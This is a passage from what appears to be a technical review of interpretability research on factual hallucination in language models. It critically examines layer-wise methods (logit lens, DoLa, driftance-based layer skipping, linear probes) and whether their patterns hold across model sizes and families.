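If recall works in stages, it can fail at more than one of them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted the errors of three models into two types. They applied the logit lens to the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token and checked whether the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer. If it never did, they concluded that the model had failed to retrieve the fact, and otherwise that it had retrieved the fact but attention had failed to select it.

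| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Errors in which the model did not retrieve the fact | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Errors in which it retrieved but did not select it | 78% | 70% | 33% |

They then replaced individual outputs with ones from runs in which the model preferred the right answer. Outputs from feed-forward networks in the lower layers mattered most for the first type of error, and outputs from attention in the upper layers mattered most for the second. This supports the idea that there are two different failures.

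The percentages are much less certain. Pythia and GPT-J are similar in size and accuracy but have nearly opposite shares. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than Pythia, but GPT-J answered slightly more of the questions correctly. Another possible reason is that the logit lens works better on some models than others. The 1% threshold is also generous, because an answer counts as retrieved if it ranks as low as 320th in Llama's vocabulary at just one layer. If a word's rank were random and independent at each of 32 layers, it would pass 28% of the time. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, but some of the "retrieved" facts may just be words that often rank fairly high.

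The right answer can also reach the last position, where the model answers, lead there for a few layers and then fall behind. This is drift across layers in the strict sense. Yu and colleagues' second type does not establish such drift, because their test shows only that the right answer was somewhere in the subject's vector. It may never have led at the last position.

A third kind of failure concerns the winner. Sometimes a more common association displaces the right answer. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) studies this in OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, so that researchers can count how often terms occur together. Suppose a question has two conditions, $A$ and $B$. The model overshadows $B$ if its answer $y$ hardly depends on it:

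$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A).$$

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes a recall failure involving two groups of statements that share some words, where one group is more common in the training data. When a prompt combines the shared words with the detail that marks the rarer group, the model ignores the detail and gives the answer that belongs to the more common group. For example, someone might ask for a female AI scientist and get a man's name, because the training data mention male AI scientists more often.

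According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 40% to 70% of the names that models gave in wrong answers belonged to something more popular than the right answer. This is weak evidence by itself, since a name drawn at random from a pool of similar ones would be more popular about half the time. The stronger evidence is that 20% to 40% of the wrong names appeared with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did, which few randomly chosen names would do. Yu and colleagues likewise found that, when their models retrieved a fact but failed to select it, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

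Displacement can occur together with either of the other failures. The model may output a famous name because it never retrieved the right one, or because the famous name became more probable than the right one late in the network. Telling these cases apart requires examining several layers with a lens that decodes them correctly.

### Does the right answer fade late or emerge late?

Two studies from 2023 made this kind of reading popular, but their results suggest opposite conclusions. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts with wrongly answered examples before the real question. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) reports that these false examples could override a correct internal answer at a critical layer, so reading the network before that layer would give a better answer than its final output. But the misleading information was in the prompt, and the model was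 following its pattern, so the result does not show that late layers damage facts when a prompt is free of errors.

Chuang and colleagues' method, DoLa, assumes that factual knowledge emerges in the late layers. It compares each token's probability at the last layer with its probability at an earlier one, and favours the tokens that have gained most. Among tokens that are reasonably likely at the last layer, the score is

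$$\text{score}(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{last}}(x)}{p_{\text{earlier}}(x)}.$$

Suppose a model is completing a sentence about Marie Curie's birthplace. The probability of "Paris" rises from 30% at an earlier layer to 45% at the last, while that of "Warsaw", the correct answer, rises from 5% to 40%. Ordinary decoding picks "Paris", but DoLa picks "Warsaw" because its probability grew eightfold, compared with 1.5-fold for "Paris". If "Warsaw" had led early and "Paris" had overtaken it late, as in the failure Halawi and colleagues describe, DoLa would make the error worse.

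Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on Llama 2 7B in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*. DoLa raised the share of truthful free-form answers on TruthfulQA from 58% to 62% and accuracy on TriviaQA from 44.4% to 45.2%. But accuracy fell from 65% to 48% on the expert part of FACTOR, a test in which models choose the factual continuation of a passage.

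Another example from Wu and colleagues helps explain why late growth is an unreliable guide. When Llama 2 7B was about to write Sun Yat-sen's name, the probability of "Sun" rose sharply in the upper layers, but so did the probabilities of "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen". Late growth may therefore indicate that a token is a name, but not that it is the right one.

There is some direct evidence that late layers can suppress a right answer, but it comes from character counting rather than factual recall. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), linear probes could read the correct count from the models' internal vectors, yet the last feed-forward network took about 7.5% of the probability away from it. Counting characters is a calculation and may not fail in the same way as recalling a stored fact. *The Shape of Wisdom* cites research in which correct and incorrect predictions followed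 similar confidence curves across layers. If most errors came from a late reversal, we would expect the curves to differ.

### Distributional Semantics Tracing

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) claim to observe drift across layers and predict errors from it. Their main experiments use four small models: SmolLM2 135M, Qwen3 0.6B, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. The questions come from Racing Thoughts, a dataset in which a small contextual clue determines the meaning of an ambiguous word. One prompt reads "I am in a forest. I see a trunk. Is it an automobile part?", and a model that answers "Yes" has missed the clue.

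At each layer, the method applies the logit lens at the answer position and keeps the highest-scoring words, or "concepts". To connect them, it finds the prompt token that most supports one concept, replaces that token with an unrelated one, and measures how much the probability of every other concept falls. This produces a small network of concepts for each layer. An AI judge rated explanations based on these networks as more faithful than those from any other method tested, averaging 0.71 against 0.59 for the next best. The judge knew the right answer and gave credit for naming the relevant clue, so a high rating doesn't establish that the network shows what caused the model's error.

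The measure of drift is the Contextual Alignment Score, or CAS. Researchers divide the concepts at layer $\ell$ into a set $C$ that fits the intended meaning and a set $D$ that fits the competing one. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at the answer position and $U_v$ the output vector of concept $v$, then

$$\text{CAS}_\ell = \frac{\sum_{v \in C} |\cos(h_\ell, U_v)|}{\sum_{v \in C \cup D} |\cos(h_\ell, U_v)|}.$$

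A score of 1 means all the alignment is with the intended meaning, and a score of 0 means none of it is. Bhatia and colleagues mark three layers on the curve. The score begins a sustained decline at the onset layer, first drops below 0.8 at the inversion layer, and stays low from the commitment layer to the end.

The main example uses the word "bank" with the clue "river" in Qwen3 0.6B. At layer 15, the map centres on "river" and "water". At layers 23 and 27, it centres on "money" and "finance" instead, and the model answers as if the bank were a financial one.

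"Inversion" is too strong a name for what happens at the second marker. Suppose the cosines are 0.30 for "river", 0.20 for "water", 0.08 for "money" and 0.07 for "finance". The score is 0.50 / 0.65 = 0.77, so this layer counts as inverted, although the intended meaning still has more than three times the weight of the competing one. The competing meaning outweighs the intended one only when the score falls below 0.5.

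A second example is closer to factual recall. The prompt describes Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, and the model names Elon Musk. Its final-layer map centres on Musk, whose name presumably occurs far more often in the training data with phrases such as "technology entrepreneur". This is a plausible case of displacement, but the published map covers only the final layer, so it cannot show whether the model favoured Ganor at an earlier layer or favoured Musk from the start.

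Across the evaluation, which used 750 examples per model, the final-layer score had a correlation of −0.863 with the error rate. Bhatia and colleagues take this as support for their claim that loss of contextual alignment is a primary cause of hallucination. But a strong correlation is partly built into the measure. At the last layer, a token's output score is essentially

$$U_v \cdot h = \|U_v\|\,\|h\|\cos(h, U_v),$$

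so the cosines in CAS are the model's own output scores without the lengths of the vectors. Bhatia and colleagues also chose the number of concepts so that the right answer, the wrong alternative and labels such as "Yes" and "No" would be among them. The final-layer score can therefore include the very tokens that decide whether the answer is right. It would be surprising if it did not track errors.

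The published plot also leaves some doubt about the size of the correlation. Its caption describes each point as a single example, but a single answer is either right or wrong and has no error rate. If the points are averages over groups of examples, the correlation is probably higher than it would be for individual answers.

Bhatia and colleagues report the correlation only for the final layer. A score from an early or middle layer would be a better test, particularly if it predicted errors that the output probabilities did not. CAS also could not serve as a warning system in its present form, because sorting the concepts into $C$ and $D$ requires knowing the intended meaning.

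The proposed cause also needs a more direct test. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the drift to associations in the training data but, unlike the earlier work on OLMo-7B, do not count them. In most of their examples, the model fails to use a clue in the prompt and may still have stored the relevant fact, such as that rivers have banks. The study therefore illustrates well how a wrong interpretation can displace the correct one in models of about a billion parameters or fewer, but it provides little evidence about how often stored facts are lost this way.

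### Driftance and skipped layers

Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, work with a larger model, LLaMA3-8B, and a measure that does not require knowing the right answer. They read the token probabilities $p_j$ after each layer $j$ with the logit lens and calculate the change from the layer before, $\Delta_j = p_j - p_{j-1}$. The "driftance" of a layer is the cosine between its change and the previous one:

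$$c_j = \frac{\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_{j-1}}{\|\Delta_j\|\,\|\Delta_{j-1}\|}.$$

A value near 1 means the layer continues in the direction of the previous step, and a value near −1 means it reverses that step. The idea comes from a theoretical result that a transformer's layers can, under certain conditions, act like steps of gradient descent, which approaches a solution by repeatedly moving downhill. Li and colleagues interpret a reversal as a step uphill, although gradient descent with large steps also zigzags on its way down.

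Driftance does not show whether a reversal helps or hurts. Suppose that only "Warsaw", the right answer, and "Paris" have any probability. If "Warsaw" goes from 40% to 60% and then to 50%, the driftance of the last step is −1. It is also −1 if "Warsaw" goes from 60% to 40% and then to 50%, even though the last step is then towards the right answer. The size of the reversal makes no difference either, so if "Warsaw" fell only from 60% to 59.9% in the first case, the driftance would still be −1.

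Li and colleagues first removed layers from the second half of LLaMA3-8B. Removing some of the deeper ones raised accuracy on TruthfulQA. On school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and math problems (GSM8K), the layers whose removal helped tended to have negative driftance. The last layer was an exception, because the output step depends on it.

Their full method, DeLask, weakens layers instead of removing them. When driftance falls below a threshold, it replaces the layer's vector with a blend:

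$$h_j \leftarrow \alpha h_j + (1-\alpha)\,h_{j-1}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta c_j}}.$$

Since $h_j$ is $h_{j-1}$ plus what the layer added, this multiplies the layer's addition by $\alpha$. In principle, a stronger reversal shrinks the addition more, but at the best setting, $\beta = 0.01$, $\alpha$ is always between 0.497 and 0.500 for the layers concerned. In practice, the method uses driftance only to choose the layers, then roughly halves what each of them adds.

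| Test, LLaMA3-8B | Unmodified | DoLa | DeLask |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one right option | 39.7% | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| FACTOR, news | 67.5% | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 54.9% | 54.7% | 55.4% |

On LLaMA3-8B, DeLask did better than the unmodified model on all nine scores that Li and colleagues report, by 0.2 to 2.0 points, while DoLa did worse on all nine. DeLask gained about one point on TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall among them.

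Even these small gains may partly reflect the choice of settings. On the version of TruthfulQA with several right options, the unmodified model scored 57.1% and DeLask scored 58.8%. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 changes $\alpha$ by at most 0.002, which should hardly matter, but DeLask's score fell to 56.6%. That drop is larger than the method's entire gain, so the gain is weak evidence that the method found the layers responsible for errors. DeLask also scored below the unmodified model with two other settings.

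Any improvement from DeLask on TriviaQA seems to depend on layers 16 to 19, just past the middle of a 32-layer network, rather than on the deepest layers. The score was 72.7% when DeLask could act from layer 16 onwards, but 71.5% when it started at layer 20 and 71.4% when it started at layer 24, both slightly below the unmodified model's score.

If skipping a layer improves a test score, the layer's output was, on balance, lowering that score, but this does not show that the layer had erased a fact. Skipping a layer also changes the input to every later layer, and that change may help for reasons unrelated to recall, as the gain in mathematics suggests. Testing many layers and selecting those whose removal helps will also turn up some improvements by chance.

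Such reversals are not unusual. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3. The vectors that two neighbouring layers add have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and the pattern appears on nearly all tokens. In answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged 12.4 such corrections and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers and dates were also among the tokens with the most corrections. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible features and the next layer removes those that do not fit.

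This cancellation occurs between the vectors that layers add, whereas negative driftance concerns the probabilities that the lens reads from the running sum. The cancellation is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, while DeLask acts only in the second half. But it undermines the assumption that a layer which reverses its predecessor is probably making a mistake. Li and colleagues compare driftance with accuracy layer by layer. To show that driftance signals hallucination, they would need to check whether reversals are more common before wrong answers than before right answers to similar questions.

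## Do the same layer patterns appear in larger models?

A layer pattern found in a small model may be much weaker in a larger one, appear at a different relative depth, or be missing. Suppose a probe on a 16-layer model predicts correctness best at layer 8 and much less well at the last layer. If the probe on an 80-layer model peaks at layer 40, a method that weakens layers from the halfway point onwards starts at the peak in both models. If it peaks at layer 64, the method starts too early. If the larger model's last layer predicts correctness nearly as well as its best layer, there is little for the method to recover.

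The results for the alignment score and driftance come mainly from models with about 1 and 8 billion parameters, so they are not enough to show whether the same layer patterns appear in larger models. Other studies have applied one method to models of several sizes.

### Six models from 1 to 13 billion parameters

Marín ran seven models on the same 300 questions about financial rules, medicine and transport. One question asks whether a patient on warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. Marín used forced completion, which supplies an answer instead of having the model generate one. One run appended the right answer to each question, another appended the wrong answer, and a third appended nothing. At each layer, a linear probe then classified the runs as right-answer or wrong-answer, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

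Both runs of a forced completion contain the same question, so the probe cannot succeed just by recognising easy questions. But the wrong token is supplied first and the model's internal state results from it, whereas in free generation the internal state leads to the wrong token. The method can therefore show how a network processes a false answer, but not how a right answer is lost before the model replies.

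The table gives results for six of the models. Its last column comes from the logit lens in the wrong-answer run. It shows the right answer's share of the two candidate answers' combined probability, at the layer where that share is lowest.

| Model | Peak probe accuracy | Relative depth of peak | Accuracy at last layer | Fall | Right answer's lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
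| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The same pattern appears in all six models, which cover every size Marín could measure. The probe is most accurate well before the last layer, and its accuracy then falls by 0.07 to 0.12. Part of this fall is due to chance, because the peak is the highest of 17 to 41 noisy readings, while the last layer's accuracy is a single reading. Accuracy at the peak also varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between parts of the data, about as much as the fall.

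Among the Llama models, the peak rises with size, from 0.74 to 0.78 to 0.85. Its relative depths in the paper's table are 0.41, 0.45 and 0.35, which correspond to roughly layers 7, 13 and 14. The peak therefore moves deeper with size, as it does according to a caption in the paper, only if one counts layers from the bottom. The largest of the three models also belongs to an older generation, so the comparison is not quite within one family.

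The last column shows a similar trend in the Llama models. In the lens output, the wrong answer is at most 3 times as likely as the right one at 1 billion parameters, and at most 11.5 times as likely at 13 billion. But Gemma 2 2B matches the 13-billion-parameter model, so the difference between two families can be as large as the difference between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Marín mentions Gemma's attention design and its limit on output scores as possible reasons, but did not test either.

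The meaning of the low share is also unclear. Marín calls the pattern a rejection of the wrong answer, but acknowledges that the vector may just still contain the token the researcher appended. The right-answer runs fit the second explanation, because in them the lens ends up favouring the right answer, with a share of 0.72 to 0.93. The lens therefore favours whichever answer the model has just read in both sets of runs. Marín proposes a control that appends an unrelated word instead.

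Marín measured how each appended answer shifts the vector from its value in the run without an answer. In all six models, right and wrong answers shift it by nearly the same distance, with average lengths within 5.5% of each other. But the directions of the shifts diverge, and the cosine between them falls from 1.00 at the start to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers.

However, the starting value of 1.00 is odd, because the starting vectors should differ if the two runs ended in different tokens. The method requires a single token, but the sample answers in the paper are whole sentences, and even "acetaminophen" is probably several tokens in most of these vocabularies. It is therefore unclear which token the measurements describe.

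Marín also looked for a single layer that accounts for the preference, by copying the vector from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run at one layer at a time. This had almost no effect on average in LLaMA-2 13B and only a small, erratic effect in Mistral 7B. Marín concludes that many layers may contribute to the preference. But if the runs differ only in their last token, the copy should fully restore the right answer at every layer, because the vectors at all earlier positions are already the same in both runs. An effect near zero therefore suggests a fault in the procedure. Of the three models tested, only StableLM-2 came close to the expected result, and Marín excluded it because it recovered almost fully at every layer.

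### Is the peak always near the middle?

*Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that linear probes best separate true from false answers at 46% to 53% of a model's depth, regardless of its size. Yocam and colleagues gave three models true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and trained a probe at every layer. The probes worked best at layer 6 of 12 in OPT-125M, layer 17 of 32 in Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and layer 15 of 32 in LLaMA 3-8B.

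Three models from three different families cannot support such a general claim, because differences between the families could cancel out any effect of size. The peaks are also quite flat. In OPT-125M, every layer from 4 to 9 has an AUROC within 0.03 of the best, which is less than the shift of about 0.04 expected from chance at this level with 150 test items. The same paper also measures the gap between the probe's average scores for false and true answers. On that measure, OPT-125M peaks at layer 9, or 75% depth, while the two larger models still peak near the middle.

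Marín's results do not fit the claim either, with peaks at a relative depth of 0.21 in StableLM-2 and 0.35 in LLaMA-2 13B. Both studies also use prepared answers. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to ordinary use in *DRIFT*. They had each model write its own answers, used GPT-4o to mark them, and trained a small neural network to predict from one layer's vectors whether an answer was right. These layers gave the best predictions on a set of questions about people, places and things:

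| Model | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | about 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 20 of 28 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | about 28 of 35 | 0.80 |

These models are similar in size, and two have the same nominal parameter count, yet their peaks are spread over more than a third of the network. If model family alone can move the peak this far, we can learn almost nothing about the effect of size by comparing a small model from one developer with a large one from another.

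*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested hallucination detectors on 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, it tested one of its detectors on six layers separately. This detector averages the vectors over the tokens of an answer and then applies a linear classifier. HaluBench, the other test in the table, contains questions from several fields, with labels from an automated judge.

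| Relative depth | AUROC, TruthfulQA | AUROC, HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 85% | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Detection keeps improving well past the middle layers and levels off at 80% to 85% depth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test deeper layers, so detection could still get worse in the last 15% of the network. But the results clearly do not show the peak at half depth that Yocam and colleagues would predict.

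It is unclear whether the peak moves towards the output in very large models. When Yocam and colleagues averaged the vectors over all tokens in LLaMA 3-8B, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was highest at 44% depth, at 0.86, and had fallen to 0.80 by 78% depth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it was still rising at that point. However, Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the smaller model, reached at most 0.66 on questions from the same test with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's main detectors. This gap between similar models suggests that the two studies' set-ups differ too much to compare the positions of the peaks.

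A probe also shows only where information is readable, not where the model uses it. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, directly tested how Llama 3.1 70B uses information about 50 chemical elements. They gave it the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element" and replaced the vector at the last word with an artificial one. They fitted a spiral to the vectors of the other elements, with atomic number along its length and one turn for each full set of columns in the periodic table. The artificial vector was the point on the spiral where the missing element should be.

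After the replacement at layer 20 of 80, 72% of the atomic numbers the model produced were within 2 of the correct one, compared with 10% when the atomic numbers were shuffled. Replacements after about layer 30 failed, partly because by then the model had switched to producing words instead of numbers. The useful range is therefore roughly 25% to 38% of the depth. In GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, the earlier causal tracing experiments found the largest effect at the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48, or 31%. Among these results, this overlap is the best sign that a stage of recall stays at the same relative depth as models grow, although the two experiments intervene differently. The spiral also captures more than chemistry, since 48% of the predictions were within 2 even when the prompt only asked for ordinary numbers.

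### Do late layers lose less in larger models?

Comparing how strong the late fall is requires some care, because larger models know more of the facts in a test. Suppose a small model knows 40 of 100 facts and a large one knows 80. In both, a probe at the best layer sorts true from false correctly for 95% of the known facts and guesses on the rest. At the last layer, it gets only 75% of the known facts right. Then the accuracies are:

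| | Best layer | Last layer | Fall | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 44% |
| Large model | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 44% |

The large model has a higher peak and a fall twice as big, although the layers of both models process a known fact in exactly the same way. The rise in Marín's Llama peaks from 0.74 to 0.85 could have arisen in the same way. Marín did not measure which answer each model would have given if it had not been forced to give a particular one, so this cannot be checked.

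The last column of the example allows a fairer comparison, so the next table gives the same quantity for the models in Marín and in Yocam and colleagues. Marín's percentages are based on accuracy, and those for Yocam and colleagues on AUROC. Both measures have a chance level of 0.5, but the percentages are strictly comparable only within each study.

| Model | Study | Above chance at peak | Above chance at last layer | Share lost |
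|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Yocam and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.08 | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Marín | 0.24 | 0.12 | 50% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | Marín | 0.29 | 0.22 | 24% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Marín | 0.28 | 0.17 | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Marín | 0.28 | 0.21 | 25% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Yocam and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.33 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | Marín | 0.32 | 0.25 | 22% |
| LLaMA 3-8B | Yocam and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.34 | 16% |
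| LLaMA-2 13B | Marín | 0.35 | 0.26 | 26% |

The smallest model loses the most in both studies. From 3 billion parameters upwards, the loss stays between 15% and 26%, with no clear trend. The late fall therefore seems strongest in very small models, but there is no sign that it disappears between 3 and 13 billion parameters.

Lei and Cooper extend the comparison to 70 billion parameters. Testing facts from the periodic table avoids much of the problem of unequal knowledge, because even small Llama models have probably seen the table many times. They trained linear probes to read an element's group (its column in the table) from the last token of two kinds of prompt. After a prompt such as "The group of Mg is", the next token is the answer. After "What is the group of Mg?", the reply usually begins with a word like "The".

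The probes identified the group much less accurately in the late layers when the prompts were questions than when they were unfinished sentences. Lei and Cooper report that larger models lost less of this information, but they do not quantify the difference.

This late loss is not a mistake, because a model that is about to write "The" does not need the group number at that position and can retrieve it again when it has to write it. Lei and Cooper chose facts that they were confident the models had learned. In another experiment, they asked about an element's atomic number and tried to read its group, which the prompt had not mentioned. This worked about as well as with a direct prompt up to the middle layers, but much less well in later layers. Late layers therefore discard some information because the next token doesn't require it. If larger models discard less of it, that may just be because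 their vectors have more room, and it would not follow that they make fewer errors in which a right answer is lost before the output.

Intervening at the peak would test more directly whether what happens there affects errors. Yocam and colleagues tried this at the best layer, where they damped 50 of the vector's dimensions that they associated with false answers during generation. On 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, LLaMA 3-8B's correct answers rose from 29 to 33, while OPT-125M and Phi-3-mini each got one fewer right. The researchers suggest that the method may need a minimum model size to work, but a difference of four questions is too small to support that.

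### Are errors easier to detect in larger models?

The signal that separates right answers from wrong ones could also grow stronger with model size, whichever layer it is in. Bhatnagar and colleagues expected this because they thought larger models compute more internally than their outputs show. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The signal's AUROC improved with size on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro but stayed about the same on the open-ended questions about people, places and things.

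They also report that another measure, AURAC, improved on both tests, by 12.7 points from the smallest to the largest model on MMLU-Pro. They calculate it by discarding the answers with the lowest detector scores step by step and averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. A detector that scored answers at random would leave accuracy unchanged at every step, so its AURAC would equal the model's accuracy. AURAC therefore rises when a larger model answers more questions correctly, even if the detector's scores are random. This leaves only the AUROC results, which are mixed, as evidence about the theory.

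*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) found more consistent gains in 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The method takes a fixed reply, such as "Sure", and calculates the gradient, which is how each weight in certain feed-forward matrices would have to change to make that reply more likely after a given question. In each layer, the method compares the gradient's direction with the average direction for questions that the model had answered correctly or wrongly. A small classifier then combines the results.

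| TriviaQA, AUROC | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 7 billion), gradients | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5, output confidence | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Falcon3 (1 to 10 billion), gradients | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Falcon3, output confidence | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 (1 to 12 billion), gradients | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3, output confidence | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Both gradients and ordinary output confidence predict errors better in the larger models of all three families, and the gap between the two stays at 0.07 to 0.08 throughout. That gap should widen if larger models computed more and more information that did not show up in their output. Kamat and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for training and testing, so higher accuracy alone cannot explain the gains, although larger models may still make different kinds of mistakes.

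The method is less informative about where the signal is located. According to the abstract, more than 97% of it is concentrated in the last five layers. In the detailed results, a classifier that uses only the last five layers reaches 98% to 99% of the full accuracy, but one that uses only the first five still reaches 96% to 97%. The gap is 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points and shows no trend with model size. Early layers do so well because a network calculates gradients backwards from the output, so the first layer's gradient already reflects everything that happens in the later layers. This gradient cannot be compared with a probe on the first layer's vector, which reflects only what came before.

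The figures are also strangely regular. In all 11 models, accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, is exactly 0.1 points higher than on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so chance should shift each result by more than a point. The smooth growth with size therefore deserves some caution until others replicate the result.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results cover a wider range of sizes. The table shows how well a linear probe on the last token at a single layer detected false answers in three pairs of models. The two Llama models are from different versions, 3.1 and 3.3.

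| Family | Parameters | AUROC, TruthfulQA | AUROC, HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | 0.66 and 0.75 | 0.82 and 0.91 |
| Qwen3 | 8 and 32 billion | 0.67 and 0.71 | 0.89 and 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 and 12 billion | 0.63 and 0.66 | 0.90 and 0.94 |

The larger model scores higher in all three pairs on TruthfulQA and in two of the three on HaluBench. Across all 12 models, Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider size irrelevant on HaluBench, where Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, does about as well as models with 24 or 72 billion.

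### How much of this is the test itself?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu mainly wanted to find out how much of the detectors' apparent success comes from how the tests are built. In many tests, the model reads a prepared answer instead of writing one, and the true answers differ from the false ones in wording, so a probe can learn the wording. As a control, they compared the texts of the answers without using a language model. This comparison reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular hallucination test.

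One of their own detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval with Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same test. Most of the earlier score had therefore come from the prepared answers.

On TruthfulQA, the text comparison scored 0.69. Four of the six TruthfulQA scores in the table above are lower than that, so wording alone could explain most of the improvement with size. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama model clearly exceeds the text comparison, by 0.06. Yocam and colleagues also used prepared TruthfulQA answers for their probes, so wording may have contributed to their peaks too. The paper is inconsistent about HaluBench. It describes the text comparison as no better than chance, but the main results table puts it at 0.77. The best probes scored about 0.14 above even the higher figure, so they seem to detect something beyond the wording.

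On RAGTruth, most of the 22 detectors performed close to chance on Llama-3.3-70B, with the linear probe scoring 0.46. RAGTruth tests answers based on supplied documents, and errors in using a document differ from errors in recalling a fact. Still, the result shows that a large model's errors are not always easy to detect from its layers.

### Family, tokenizer and precision

Small and large models usually differ in more than size, and each of these other differences can look like an effect of size. Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, provides an example of how badly an extrapolation can fail. Noël treats the tokens of a statement as points and the attention between them as links, then measures how tightly the links hold the points together. In three small GPT-2 models, false statements ended up more tightly connected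 at the last layer than true ones. The gap grew from 0.03 with 6 layers to 0.04 with 12 and 0.06 with 24, so extrapolating would suggest an even larger gap in a bigger model.

In the GPT-2 models, false statements were more connected than true ones, and the difference grew with model size. The direction reversed in all three models from newer families. False statements were less connected than true ones by 0.03 in both Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3-mini, and by 0.60 in Qwen2.5-7B. The experiments are small, with three true statements per GPT-2 model as a baseline, so the exact values mean little.

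Probe performance varies by model family at large sizes too. On TruthfulQA, the linear probe in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study scored 0.87 in Qwen2.5-72B and 0.75 in Llama-3.3-70B. The two models are almost the same size, but the gap between their scores is larger than the gain from the 8-billion-parameter to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can hide a layer pattern. For Qwen2 1.5B, the seventh model in Marín's study, probe accuracy was 0.50 at every layer. Llama 3.2 1B does have the pattern, so the Qwen2 result doesn't show that small models lack it. Marín explains the result by saying that Qwen2's tokenizer broke several of the answers into fragments, so the measurements came from the wrong position.

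Larger models are also more likely to be run at reduced precision so that they fit into the available memory. Hussain and Kantarcioglu rounded the weights of all 12 models to 4 bits for this reason. With Qwen3-32B on TruthfulQA, this produced invalid values at four layers, and they had to repeat the measurement at 8 bits. The two Qwen3 models compared in the table, 8B and 32B, therefore differ in precision as well as size. The experiments with invented biographies showed that rounding to 4 bits can remove a large part of what a model has stored, and the effect may not be equal across layers or model sizes.

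Reporting only the best layer's result gives models with more layers an advantage, because the highest of many results is more likely to be high by chance. The best result is the highest of 17 in Llama 3.2 1B and of 41 in LLaMA-2 13B, counting the vectors that enter the first layer. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and measuring it on another removes this advantage.

A comparison within the Pythia suite would avoid most of these problems, though only up to 12 billion parameters. It would still need to separate facts that all the models recall from those that only the larger ones recall. For the shared facts, the larger models' ability to recall more facts could not explain a change in the position or strength of the peak.

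## In which layers does confidence become calibrated?

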